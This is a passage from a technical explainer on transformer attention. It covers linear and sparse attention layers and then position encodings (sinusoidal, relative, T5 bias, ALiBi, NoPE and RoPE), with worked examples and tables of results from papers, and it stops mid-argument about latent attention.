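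A sparse layer has a table of weights, but most of its entries are zero on long texts. These zeros usually mean that the main heads never compared the token's key with the query, whereas a weight near 0 in a layer with full attention means that the key matched the query much worse than some other key did. The main heads all use the indexer's selection, so a zero in every head is not independent evidence that the token is irrelevant. Finding out why a token got no weight requires examining the indexer's scores, and sometimes those of another layer. In Tencent's Hy4, for example, some layers reuse selections that an indexer made elsewhere in the stack.

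### Layers without a table of weights

Linear attention removes the softmax altogether. In its simplest form, the raw dot products serve as weights, and the sum can then be rearranged:

zᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ) qᵢ = Sᵢ qᵢ

The matrix Sᵢ does not depend on the query, so the model can update it token by token, with Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ kᵢᵀ, and discard the individual keys and values. Ordinary attention can't do this because the softmax exponentiates each score separately. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer describes the memory of one linear head in Kimi K3 as a 128 × 128 matrix. The keys and values of an ordinary head, with 128 components each, would take up as much space after 64 tokens.

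Simple addition soon clutters a memory of this size. If two tokens have the same key, a later query gets the sum of their values. DeltaNet, an improved version of linear attention, first looks up what the memory currently returns for the new key and then corrects it. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, gives the update as

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ − βᵢ (Sᵢ₋₁ kᵢ − vᵢ) kᵢᵀ

where βᵢ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that the key has length 1, the memory returns 3 for it, and the new value is 5. Simple addition would change the stored value to 8. With βᵢ = 1, DeltaNet replaces 3 with 5, and with βᵢ = 0.5 it moves halfway, to 4.

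Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, also lets old content fade. Before each correction, it multiplies every key dimension of the memory by its own factor. In the notation of *SWGDN* (2026), slightly adapted, the update is

S′ᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ Diag(γᵢ)

Sᵢ = S′ᵢ + βᵢ (vᵢ − S′ᵢ kᵢ) kᵢᵀ

where γᵢ is the list of factors. An older variant, Gated DeltaNet, has one factor for the whole matrix. With separate factors, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains, the layer can preserve some dimensions while it clears others. But a single number, βᵢ, still controls both how much of the old value the layer erases and how much of the new one it writes.

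The layer computes no attention weights at any point. One can reconstruct something similar afterwards by expanding the update, which expresses the output as a sum over earlier values:

zᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ vⱼ

cᵢⱼ = βⱼ kⱼᵀ Mⱼ₊₁ Mⱼ₊₂ … Mᵢ qᵢ

Mᵣ = Diag(γᵣ)(I − βᵣ kᵣ kᵣᵀ)

Here I is the identity matrix, and for j = i the product of matrices M is omitted. These coefficients are harder to interpret than attention weights. They can be negative, need not sum to 1, and depend on all the tokens between j and i, because each later correction may overwrite part of what token j stored in the memory. A small cᵢⱼ can mean that token j never matched the query, or that a later token with a similar key overwrote what token j stored.

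The fixed size of the memory also makes retrieval less precise. A space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 keys at right angles to one another, so in a long text the stored associations have to overlap. To compensate, Alibaba's hybrid model Qwen3-Next keeps one attention layer for every three DeltaNet layers, as Raschka notes.

### What is left to read in a current model

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, combines several of these designs. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, meaning that its training started from K3's parameters. Both models have 93 layers, of which 69 use Kimi Delta Attention. In K3, the other 24 used latent attention over the whole text. In K3.1 Pro, they keep the latent compression but attend only to the tokens that an indexer selects, up to 2,048 per query. As a result, the cache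 grew from 27 to 33 KiB per token. The extra 6 KiB is exactly the space that one 128-component indexer key in each of the 24 layers would take up.

A full set of attention weights covers much more of the processing in some of the models in the following table than in others. The last column shows how many layers compute a weight for every earlier token when the text is long. The figures come from Raschka's gallery, except those in the Llama row.

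| Model | Layers | Cache per token | Layers with a full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80 grouped-query | 320 KiB | 80 of 80 |
| Domyn Edge | 12 grouped-query, 24 grouped-query with a window of 1,024 tokens | 144 KiB | 12 of 36 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16 grouped-query, 48 linear | 64 KiB | 16 of 64 |
| Kimi K3 | 24 latent, 69 linear | 27 KiB | 24 of 93 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 78 latent and sparse | 93 KiB | 0 of 78 |
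| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 latent and sparse, 69 linear | 33 KiB | 0 of 93 |

The Kimi models K3 and K3.1 Pro also compute attention weights over earlier layers, separate from those over tokens. They replace part of the residual stream's plain sum with Attention Residuals, which use attention scores to set how much each group of earlier layers contributes. These weights show which earlier layers a later layer draws on. According to Raschka, Attention Residuals slightly but consistently improve performance and add about 4% to the cost of training.

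A plot of token-to-token attention in K3.1 Pro can therefore cover only 24 of its 93 layers, and in those layers it can include at most 2,048 earlier tokens for each query. A token that gets no weight in any of the 24 layers can still influence the output through the memories of the other 69 layers.

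## How does a transformer know the order of its tokens?

In the formulas so far, an attention score depends only on the two residual stream vectors that a head compares, not on where their tokens are in the text. Without a causal mask or some added signal about position, attention ignores word order. For example, suppose "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have one token per word. To compute its output at "dog", an unmasked head compares the query of "dog" with the keys of all three words and adds up three weighted values. These three terms are the same in both sentences, so their sum is too. The feed-forward part processes each position separately, so "dog" still has the same vector in both sentences after any number of layers.

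The general argument fits on one line. Let P be a matrix that reorders the rows of Q, K and V, as if someone had shuffled the text:

softmax(PQ(PK)ᵀ / √dₖ) PV = P softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) PᵀPV = P softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The softmax treats each row separately and doesn't depend on the order of the entries, so reordering its input reorders its output in the same way. PᵀP is the identity matrix and drops out. Reordering the inputs therefore only reorders the outputs. For the same reason, two copies of a word, such as "the" in "the dog chased the cat", keep identical vectors in every layer.

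Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018) found in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* that an English-to-German translation model scored 25.8 BLEU with position information and 12.5 without it. The version without it may have kept about half the score partly because its decoder still had a causal mask.

### Adding a vector for each position

Vaswani and colleagues added a vector pᵢ to the embedding eᵢ at position i, so "dog" enters the first layer with a different vector in first place than in third. They computed these vectors from sines and cosines:

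pᵢ = (sin ω₀i, cos ω₀i, sin ω₁i, cos ω₁i, …)

ωᵣ = 10000^(−2r/d)

Each sine and cosine pair works like a clock hand that turns at its own speed. With d = 512, the fastest hand completes a turn in about 6 tokens and the slowest in more than 60,000. The fast hands help tell apart neighbouring positions, and the slow ones distant parts of a text.

Vaswani and colleagues chose this form because they expected it to make attention by distance easy to learn. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) derives the reason from the angle-addition rules. For a shift of c positions,

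sin ω(i + c) = cos(ωc) · sin ωi + sin(ωc) · cos ωi

cos ω(i + c) = −sin(ωc) · sin ωi + cos(ωc) · cos ωi

The factors cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) depend on the shift c but not on the position i, so one fixed matrix turns pᵢ into pᵢ₊c for every i. A head could include the matrix for c = −1 in W_Q. The positional part of its query at position i would then be pᵢ₋₁, which best matches the key at position i − 1, so the head would attend to the previous token anywhere in the text.

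The model has to learn such a matrix, because the plain product of two position vectors gives only the distance between them:

pᵢ · pⱼ = Σᵣ cos(ωᵣ(i − j))

The cosine is the same for i − j and j − i, so the product doesn't distinguish a token three places back from one three places ahead. The 2021 survey *Position Information in Transformers* describes a variant called TENER that encodes direction and did much better than a standard transformer at finding names in text.

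Many models, including BERT and GPT-3, learn the position vectors in training instead of computing them. Vaswani and colleagues tried both and got nearly identical translation scores. Learned vectors can take any form that helps, but no formula relates them to each other, so learning to attend from position 5 to position 4 doesn't automatically teach a model to attend from 105 to 104. The model also has no learned vector for positions beyond the longest training text. The sine formula gives a vector even for position 1,000,000, though a model may not be able to use it.

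Added vectors are flexible because position and content can interact. With A for the QK map W_QᵀW_K, the first layer's score splits into four terms:

√dₖ · sᵢⱼ = eᵢᵀA eⱼ + eᵢᵀA pⱼ + pᵢᵀA eⱼ + pᵢᵀA pⱼ

The first term compares two words and the last compares two positions. The middle terms compare a word with a position, so a verb can attend to the start of the text whatever word is there. But the model receives pᵢ only once, before the first layer, in the same vector as the word's meaning. Later layers have to recover the position from that vector.

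### Putting distance into the score

For grammar, it usually matters more that an adjective stands just before a noun than that it is the 57th token. Shaw and colleagues therefore removed the position vectors and gave each head a learned vector for each distance, which it adds to the key:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · (kⱼ + a_c) / √dₖ

Here c is the offset j − i, limited to a range from −K to K, so all tokens more than K places away in one direction share a vector. A second set of vectors adds the offset to the values, so later layers can use how far away the information came from. Because the query multiplies a_c, the distances that receive more attention can depend on the word. For example, an adjective can attend more to the next token, while a verb attends more to earlier ones.

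In the larger of their two models, relative vectors raised the English-to-German score from 27.9 to 29.2 and the English-to-French score from 41.2 to 41.5, but training ran 7% fewer steps per second. Adding sinusoidal vectors as well brought no further benefit. With K = 0, all offsets share one vector, and this is the model that scored 12.5. With K = 1, the model can only distinguish "earlier", "here" and "later", but it scored 25.5. Larger values of K, up to 256, gave scores between 25.8 and 25.9. Distinguishing earlier tokens from later ones was therefore nearly enough, presumably because several layers can combine such comparisons into finer information about order.

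Google's T5 model has a simpler version, which *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced. Each head learns a single number for each range of distances and adds it to the score:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ + b(i − j)

Since the softmax exponentiates scores, a bias of 0.69 doubles a token's weight relative to a token with no bias. T5 has 32 such biases per head. In a decoder, each distance from 0 to 15 has its own bias, and longer distances share biases in ranges that widen as the distance grows. For instance, distances 46 to 51 share one bias, and all distances from 128 upwards share another. An encoder divides the 32 biases between the two directions, so earlier and later tokens have separate biases (*Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation*, 2023).

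A T5 head can learn any preference over short distances, such as a strong one for the token two places back. But its bias is the same for every query, so unlike Shaw's vectors, it can't favour one distance for adjectives and another for verbs. A single layer also can't distinguish a token 200 places back from one 2,000 places back, though later layers can build up longer distances from shorter ones.

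Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, found that the T5 bias at least halved training speed in their set-up, although they cite another group that measured a slowdown of only 8.7% with other software and hardware. Their own method, ALiBi (attention with linear biases), learns nothing about position. It subtracts a fixed penalty that grows with distance:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ − m(i − j)

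The slope m differs between heads. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. Suppose that the fourth token's query matches all four available keys equally well, so that without a penalty each would get a weight of 0.25:

| Token | Distance | Penalty, m = 1/2 | Weight | Penalty, m = 1/256 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.102 | 0.012 | 0.249 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.167 | 0.008 | 0.250 |
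| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.276 | 0.004 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.455 | 0 | 0.251 |

For a token 100 places back, the penalty is 50 in the steep head and 0.39 in the shallow one. No plausible match between query and key can offset a penalty of 50, so the steep head is in effect limited to nearby tokens, while distance has little effect on the shallow head. ALiBi also always penalises the farther of two tokens more, so it cannot by itself make a head give more weight to the previous token than to the current one, which a T5 bias can do with two numbers.

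Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys. According to the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), RoPE keeps the ordinary dot product, while older relative methods often need extra terms for every pair of tokens, which complicates fast implementations.

### Why a decoder can do without any of this

The permutation argument depends on every position attending to every other. A causal mask breaks this symmetry. In "dog bites man", a masked head averages over one token at "dog", two at "bites" and three at "man", so "dog" gets a different output when it comes first than when it comes third.

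Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained decoders with no positional encoding, a design now known as NoPE, and compared them with otherwise identical decoders that had one. They also trained BERT-style encoders, which have no causal mask. The table gives each model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token. A perplexity of 13 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. The decoders and encoders have different tasks, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

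| Encoding | Decoder, Wikipedia articles | Decoder, mixed texts | Encoder, mixed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.97 | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned vectors | 20.42 | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sinusoidal vectors | 20.16 | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 12.51 | 4.00 |

Without positional encodings, the encoder failed, but the decoders came close to those that had them. On the mixed texts, the gap between the NoPE and ALiBi decoders shrank from 2.21 at 125 million parameters to 0.59 at 1.3 billion, though NoPE still came last in every comparison of decoders.

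A construction by Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, shows how a decoder could count. Suppose that every text begins with a special start token. One head in the first layer gives all tokens the same key, so at position i each available token gets a weight of 1/i. Its value is 1 for the start token and 0 for everything else. The output is therefore

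zᵢ = (1/i) · 1 + (1/i) · 0 + … + (1/i) · 0 = 1/i

The feed-forward part can convert 1/i into i, since a large enough network can approximate any such function. From the second layer on, a head can then build distance into its scores. If two components of the query are (1, −i) and the matching components of the key are (j, 1), they contribute

1 · j + (−i) · 1 = −(i − j)

to the dot product. This is ALiBi's linear penalty, which the model has now assembled from the mask alone.

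The signal weakens later in the text, because 1/i falls by 0.167 between positions 2 and 3 but by only 0.0001 between positions 100 and 101. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) therefore rates it as weaker than giving the model a separate vector for each position.

Without positional encoding, a masked transformer needs more than one layer to tell the order of earlier words. At the last word of "dog bites man today", a single layer adds up the same four terms as in "man bites dog today". The sums differ in the second layer, because "man" has by then taken in information from "dog" and "bites" in the first sentence but only from itself in the second.

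The construction proves that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. Haviv and colleagues looked for position information in their trained 1.3-billion-parameter models using probes, small networks trained to predict a token's position from its residual stream while the language model stays fixed. In the NoPE model, the probe could not predict position from the first layer's vectors. Within four layers, the model's vectors held more position information than those of the ALiBi model, and by the middle of the stack they held about as much as those of the model with learned position vectors. The probe's predictions became less precise towards the end of the text, as expected from a signal like 1/i.

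A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Haviv and colleagues also shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen token. The average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. The model therefore depends on word order, though this test does not show whether it uses absolute positions or only relative ones.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found some evidence that decoders without positional encoding (NoPE) learn relative positions. They trained small decoders on synthetic tasks and compared the models' attention weights on the same input. NoPE's weights were most similar to those of the model with the T5 bias and least similar to those of the models with absolute position vectors and RoPE. However, for each layer they compared only the most similar pair of heads from the two models, so the other heads could behave quite differently.

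A decoder without positional embeddings contains some position information even before training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models Without Positional Embeddings* (2023) applied probes to a decoder with random, frozen parameters and random input vectors. The probes could still predict positions, more accurately with more layers. This is possible because an average of i independent random vectors has 1/i of the variance of a single one, so an untrained head that spreads its weight evenly over the current and earlier tokens produces smaller outputs at later positions.

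### Why explicit encodings speed up training

Nearly all language models add a positional encoding, even though the causal mask can already supply information about position. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* that models without one (NoPE models) can represent position but are slow to learn attention patterns that depend on it.

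They begin with an extreme case, a text made of one token repeated, with no separate start token. In the first layer all values equal the same vector v, so every head outputs

zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ v = v

at every position. The remaining steps treat all positions alike, so the vectors stay identical through the whole network. The keys are identical too, which makes every attention weight exactly 1/i. The model gives the same prediction after the third token as after the thirtieth, so it could not learn that such runs usually stop after ten. The counting method of Kazemnejad and colleagues fails here because no token has a distinctive value.

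When all the tokens in a text are identical, RoPE still makes the attention weights uneven, but Gelberg and colleagues note that the output is constant, because any weighted average of identical values is the same. This also holds for ALiBi and the T5 bias. Gelberg and colleagues also prove that on such a text the loss gives a NoPE model no gradient for its queries and keys, and they exempt RoPE from this result. That exemption seems mistaken, because if moving weight between tokens cannot change the output, the loss cannot train the attention weights in a RoPE model either. Position vectors added to the embeddings avoid the problem because they make the values differ.

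Real texts are not constant, so the main theorem covers texts whose token vectors are merely similar. It measures how strongly a head's weights follow a positional pattern:

A = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ, with Σⱼ cᵢⱼ = 0 for every i

The numbers cᵢⱼ describe the pattern. For attention to the current token, cᵢᵢ is 1 and the others are −1/(i − 1). At the fourth position, a head with all its weight on the current token contributes 1, and a head with even weights contributes 1/4 − 3 · (1/4) · (1/3) = 0. If the vectors entering the first layer of a freshly initialised NoPE model differ from their running average by at most a small amount ε, A and its derivatives with respect to W_Q and W_K are very likely to stay below a constant times ε in every layer. The constant does not depend on the length of the text. The bound carries through the layers because similar vectors have similar keys and so receive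 nearly equal weights, and averaging with nearly equal weights keeps the vectors similar for the next layer.

Gelberg and colleagues justify the premise by noting that embeddings start as small random numbers. This is not fully convincing, because models normalise the vectors before each attention layer, which enlarges small differences. Their measurements are more direct evidence. In untrained models, they computed the gradients that would push heads towards attending to the current token or the previous one. These gradients were smaller with NoPE than with RoPE in every layer, and the gap widened with depth. This is compatible with the finding that random decoders already contain position information, because that information can be in the residual stream well before any head has learned to use it to decide where to attend.

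They then trained models of 494 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of web text, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. The RoPE model had the lower loss throughout training and finished with a perplexity of 21.72, against 23.77 for NoPE, a difference of about 0.09 in loss. Other comparisons found smaller differences. In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024), a NoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters performed about as well as a RoPE model of the same design on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the length used in training. If NoPE does worse mainly because it learns more slowly at first, the difference should shrink with longer training, but these experiments differ in too many ways to test that.

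A model that learns slowly at first may still handle distance well by the end of training. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, trained small decoders to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, always within a context of 256 tokens. Models with NoPE, ALiBi and RoPE were all accurate at delays within the training range. At other delays, NoPE did best and RoPE worst, even though every token was at a position the models had seen in training.

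## How does rotary position encoding work?

Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), although it did worst in the copying test by Nevermann and Gros. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to make attention scores depend on distance without adding position vectors to the embeddings or a bias to the scores. The model rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position and leaves the values unchanged. The rotations of two tokens five places apart therefore differ by the same angle anywhere in the text. Because a dot product depends only on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them, position can affect the score only through the distance between the tokens, not through their absolute positions.

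### Rotating one pair

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of components and treats each pair as a vector in a plane. In a pair with frequency ω, the query at position i turns by iω radians and the key at position j by jω radians, where a full turn is 2π ≈ 6.28 radians. The rotation by an angle a is the matrix

R(a) = [cos a, −sin a; sin a, cos a]

Transposing this matrix reverses the rotation, so R(a)ᵀ = R(−a), and the angles of successive rotations add up. The dot product of the rotated vectors is therefore

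(R(iω)q) · (R(jω)k) = qᵀ R(iω)ᵀ R(jω) k = qᵀ R((j − i)ω) k

The positions i and j now appear only as a difference. For example, let ω be 0.5 and let the query and key both be (1, 0):

| Query position | Key position | Distance | Rotated query | Rotated key | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | (−0.80, 0.60) | (0.07, 1.00) | 0.54 |
| 105 | 103 | 2 | (−0.62, 0.79) | (0.33, 0.94) | 0.54 |
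| 9 | 3 | 6 | (−0.21, −0.98) | (0.07, 1.00) | −0.99 |

The rotated vectors differ between the first two rows, but the dot product is cos(0.5 · 2) = cos 1 = 0.54 in both. At distance 6, the dot product is cos(0.5 · 6) = cos 3 = −0.99.

Su and colleagues arrived at the rotation by working backwards from what they wanted. They looked for a function f that combines a vector with its position so that

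f(q, i) · f(k, j) = g(q, k, i − j)

for some function g. In two dimensions, this requires the angle of each vector to grow by the same amount with every position, which gives iω after i positions. For the lengths of the vectors, they chose the simplest solution, which is to leave them unchanged.

RoPE uses the same sines and cosines as the original transformer's position vectors, but multiplies by them instead of adding them. It also acts in every layer, so later layers don't have to recover the position from the residual stream. A key's rotation depends only on its own position, so the model can cache the rotated key and never has to update it.

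The research group EleutherAI helped make the method known outside China. Its *Rotary Embeddings* (2021) compares models of about 1.5 billion parameters with different position encodings. Perplexity was 9.39 with learned position vectors, 9.23 with the T5 bias and 8.78 with RoPE. The rotations added only 1–3% to the running time.

### A range of frequencies

A single pair can't identify a distance, because its score repeats. With ω = 0.5, distance 25 gives cos 12.5 = 0.998, almost the same as distance 0. RoPE therefore gives each pair in a head its own frequency:

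ωᵣ = base^(−2r/dₖ), for r = 0, 1, …, dₖ/2 − 1

The score adds up the contributions of all pairs, where q⁽ʳ⁾ and k⁽ʳ⁾ are the two components of the query and key in pair r:

sᵢⱼ = (1/√dₖ) Σᵣ qᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ · R((j − i)ωᵣ) kⱼ⁽ʳ⁾

Su and colleagues set the base to 10,000. A head with 128 components has 64 pairs. The fastest pair rotates by one radian per token, so it completes a turn in about 6 tokens. A pair in the middle takes about 628 tokens, and the slowest takes about 54,000. These frequencies are fixed in advance, so RoPE has no learned parameters of its own.

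The model can still learn which distances a head prefers, because it learns the queries and keys. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, rewrite the score in terms of lengths and angles. If the unrotated key is at an angle δ ahead of the unrotated query, the pair contributes

|q| |k| cos((i − j)ω − δ)

before the division by √dₖ. This is largest at distance δ/ω. Suppose that ω is 0.5, the query is (1, 0) and the key is (0.07, 1.00), which is 1.5 radians ahead. The contribution is only 0.07 at distance 0 but rises to 1 at distance 3. It rises again near distance 16, and a head can rule out such repeats by using other pairs that agree only at distance 3.

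### What models use the fast and slow pairs for

In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues examined Google's open model Gemma 7B, whose heads have 128 pairs each. A pair can contribute at most |q⁽ʳ⁾| |k⁽ʳ⁾| to the dot product, so they measured these two lengths and averaged them over ten Shakespeare quotations. In every layer, the slow pairs had much longer vectors on average than the rest. The values, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

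The fast pairs mattered mainly in the first and last layers. Two of the 16 heads in Gemma's first layer relied on them heavily, and both attended by position regardless of meaning, one to the current token and the other to the previous one. Barbero and colleagues show how RoPE makes a previous-token head possible. Let every query be the same vector ψ, and let every key be ψ with each pair turned ahead by its own ωᵣ. The contribution of pair r is then

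|ψ⁽ʳ⁾|² cos((i − j − 1)ωᵣ)

and all pairs reach their maximum together at distance 1. Making ψ longer increases the lead over other distances, so the head can put as much of its weight on the previous token as it needs to. Fast pairs are best for this. An error of one token lowers the cosine to 0.54 when ω is 1, but leaves it practically at 1 when ω is 0.0001.

A first-layer head with no positional encoding can't attend reliably to the previous token. If the text is a start token followed by the same word twice, both copies of the word have the same key, so neither can get more than half of the weight. Barbero and colleagues prove this only for a head with no layers before it. Kazemnejad and colleagues showed that a model without positional encoding (NoPE) can use its earlier layers to form a head that attends to the previous token.

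Gemma's heads resemble the construction to different degrees. In a current-token head in the last layer, one token scored 55.8 for itself, out of a possible 64.4 for vectors of that length, and −9.6 for the previous token. In the previous-token head, one token scored 35.3 for its predecessor, out of a possible 79.1, and 5.2 for itself. The vectors there were far from perfectly aligned, but a lead of 30 is more than enough for the softmax to give the previous token far more weight than the current one.

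Slow pairs suit matching by content, because moving a token hardly changes their contribution. Barbero and colleagues describe a Gemma head that attends to an apostrophe if it is the previous token and otherwise to the start token. Fast pairs detect the position of the apostrophe. One slow pair, with a frequency of about 0.0002, makes the start token the default by raising its score and lowering the scores of other tokens. The pair's query at ordinary tokens is about (−4.1, 11.3). The start token's key is (−2.5, 1.3), which gives a dot product of 24.9, and the keys of ordinary tokens are about (11.2, −3.5), which gives −85.5.

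This works over Gemma's whole context length of about 8,000 tokens, in which the pair makes only a quarter turn. At a distance of 8,000, the formula with δ gives 21 for the start token and −106 for ordinary tokens. But at 16,000 the same vectors would give −28 and 101, so the pair would favour ordinary tokens near the beginning over the start token. Barbero and colleagues prove more generally that, in a long enough text, some arrangement of the tokens makes a head with a single frequency attend to the wrong one.

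A pair's vector lengths show only how much it could contribute, and pairs in the middle of the range have small but nonzero lengths. Gelberg and colleagues found more direct evidence for the division of labour by rescaling RoPE for longer texts, which mostly changes the slow pairs. The average attention of positional heads stayed nearly the same, while a head that matched by content shifted its attention to other tokens.

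### Does RoPE make attention decay with distance?

Su and colleagues presented decay as one of RoPE's advantages, since distant words are usually less closely related. Their argument treats the contribution of each pair as a complex number hᵣ that turns with distance. With h equal to 0 after the last pair, summation by parts gives

|Σᵣ hᵣ e^(i𝑐ωᵣ)| ≤ maxᵣ |hᵣ₊₁ − hᵣ| · Σᵣ |Sᵣ₊₁|

where 𝑐 is the distance, i is here the imaginary unit, and Sᵣ₊₁ is the sum of the first r + 1 factors e^(i𝑐ωᵣ). As the distance grows, the factors point in increasingly different directions and partly cancel, so the right-hand side tends to fall. The claim is still common. *Why Any-Order Autoregressive Models Need Two-Stream Attention* (2026), for example, repeats it with the proviso that all else is equal.

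However, the inequality only limits how large a score can be, so a score can still rise with distance as long as it stays below the limit. The limit also applies to negative scores, and a negative score that rises towards zero gives a token more weight.

Barbero and colleagues object that demonstrations of decay usually assume a query and key that already point in the same direction, such as two vectors of ones. Rotation can then only reduce their match. If they start out misaligned, rotation can improve the match, as in the example whose score peaked at distance 3. For any nonzero query and any distance, there is a key whose score with that query peaks at that distance. They also prove that independent queries and keys with standard Gaussian components have an expected score of 0 at every distance, because rotating such a vector doesn't change its distribution. In their simulations, scores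 decayed with distance for vectors of ones but not for random vectors.

Trained queries and keys are neither constant nor random, so experiments with trained heads matter more. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) trained a single head to copy the token a fixed number of places before the last one. For targets two and three places back, the part of RoPE's attention score that depended only on distance peaked exactly at the target. RoPE solved the task, whereas ALiBi, which penalises distance, reached only 11–13% accuracy on targets two places back, where guessing gives 5%. If RoPE imposed a similar decay, it should have struggled too.

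A narrower claim about decay does hold. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, compare a key that resembles the query with a random key at the same distance. If all components are independent and have the same distribution with variance σ², the similar key's expected lead before scaling is

2σ² Σᵣ cos((i − j)ωᵣ)

A matching token's score advantage over other tokens is largest at distance 0. It shrinks with distance, with some fluctuations, as more pairs of query and key dimensions rotate out of alignment. RoPE can therefore make distant matching content harder to find, and it can do this without favouring nearby tokens in general.

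Shen, Yin and colleagues report in *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?* that decay breaks down beyond the training length. They suspect that many queries and keys form obtuse angles. This would fit the objection by Barbero and colleagues, because vectors at an obtuse angle have a negative dot product, which rotation can raise.

### Why newer models have a larger base

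Llama 1 and Llama 2 used a base of 10,000, Llama 3 raised it to 500,000, and version 0.2 of Mistral-7B uses 1,000,000. Barbero and colleagues attribute the benefit of a larger base to matching tokens by content, which needs pairs that barely turn within the text. The usual explanation had been that a larger base slows the decay of attention with distance. In a head with 128 components, raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 increases the number of pairs that turn by less than 0.001 radians per token from 15 to 30. It also lengthens the slowest pair's period from 54,000 tokens to about 2.6 million, so over a text of 128,000 tokens that pair makes a twentieth of a turn instead of more than two turns. The fastest pair still turns by one radian per token, so the model can still build previous-token heads.

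Men and colleagues derive a minimum base by requiring that a similar key have at least as high an expected score as a random one at every distance in the context. The minimum is about 27,000 for a context of 4,000 tokens, 640,000 for 32,000 and 7.8 million for 128,000.

They tested it by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on texts of 32,000 tokens with different bases. Perplexity hardly varied, but accuracy at retrieving a particular sentence dropped sharply when the base was below the predicted minimum. A base of 200,000 gave the best perplexity but very poor retrieval. They also trained a model with 2 billion parameters from scratch on texts of 4,096 tokens with a base of 100, and it could retrieve information only from about the last 500 tokens. Low perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a model can use a long text, since nearby words are often enough to predict the next one.

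The minimum base is a rough guide at best. Llama 2 had a context length of 4,096 tokens with a base of 10,000, and Llama 3.1 was designed for 128,000 tokens with a base of 500,000. Both bases are well below the minimum. One likely reason is that the derivation treats all dimension pairs as equally important, whereas trained models rely mostly on the slowly rotating ones, which stay aligned for longer. Researchers also disagree about the effect of depth. Men and colleagues expect additional layers to lower the minimum base, because information can travel in several steps. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) argues that misalignment accumulates from layer to layer, so deeper models need a larger base.

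### Rotating only some of the pairs

If slow pairs are useful because they hardly rotate, a model could stop rotating them. Barbero and colleagues tested this by training models with the Gemma 2B architecture from scratch on texts of 8,192 tokens. The table gives the models' perplexity on Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers.

| Encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
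| NoPE | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| RoPE without the fastest quarter of rotations | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| RoPE without the slowest quarter of rotations | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| RoPE with only the fastest quarter of rotations | 4.530 | 6.511 |

Removing the slowest rotations, which Barbero and colleagues describe as an improvement, gains only about 0.5% over ordinary RoPE on Wikipedia and practically nothing on FlanV2. The model can therefore do without these rotations. At the text length tested, the slowest pairs turn by less than a radian, so any large benefit would have to appear on longer texts, which Barbero and colleagues lacked the resources to test.

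Partial rotation was already in use for practical reasons. GPT-NeoX and Pythia rotate 25% of each head's components, Phi-2 rotates 40%, GLM-4.5 rotates half and the Llama models rotate all of them. Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026) compared such fractions in *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* by training models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Rotating 10% of the components gave nearly the same final loss as rotating all of them, while rotating a single pair or none gave a higher loss. In two of the runs without rotation (NoPE), the loss jumped suddenly and never recovered. At a length of 8,192 tokens, the 10% model began to fall slightly behind. Given the findings of Men and colleagues, similar losses don't guarantee similar retrieval from long texts.

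Multi-head latent attention needs partial rotation for a different reason. With full RoPE, its shortcut of applying the matrix A to the query instead of to each compressed vector cⱼ would fail, because the dot product would be

qᵢᵀ R((j − i)ω) A cⱼ

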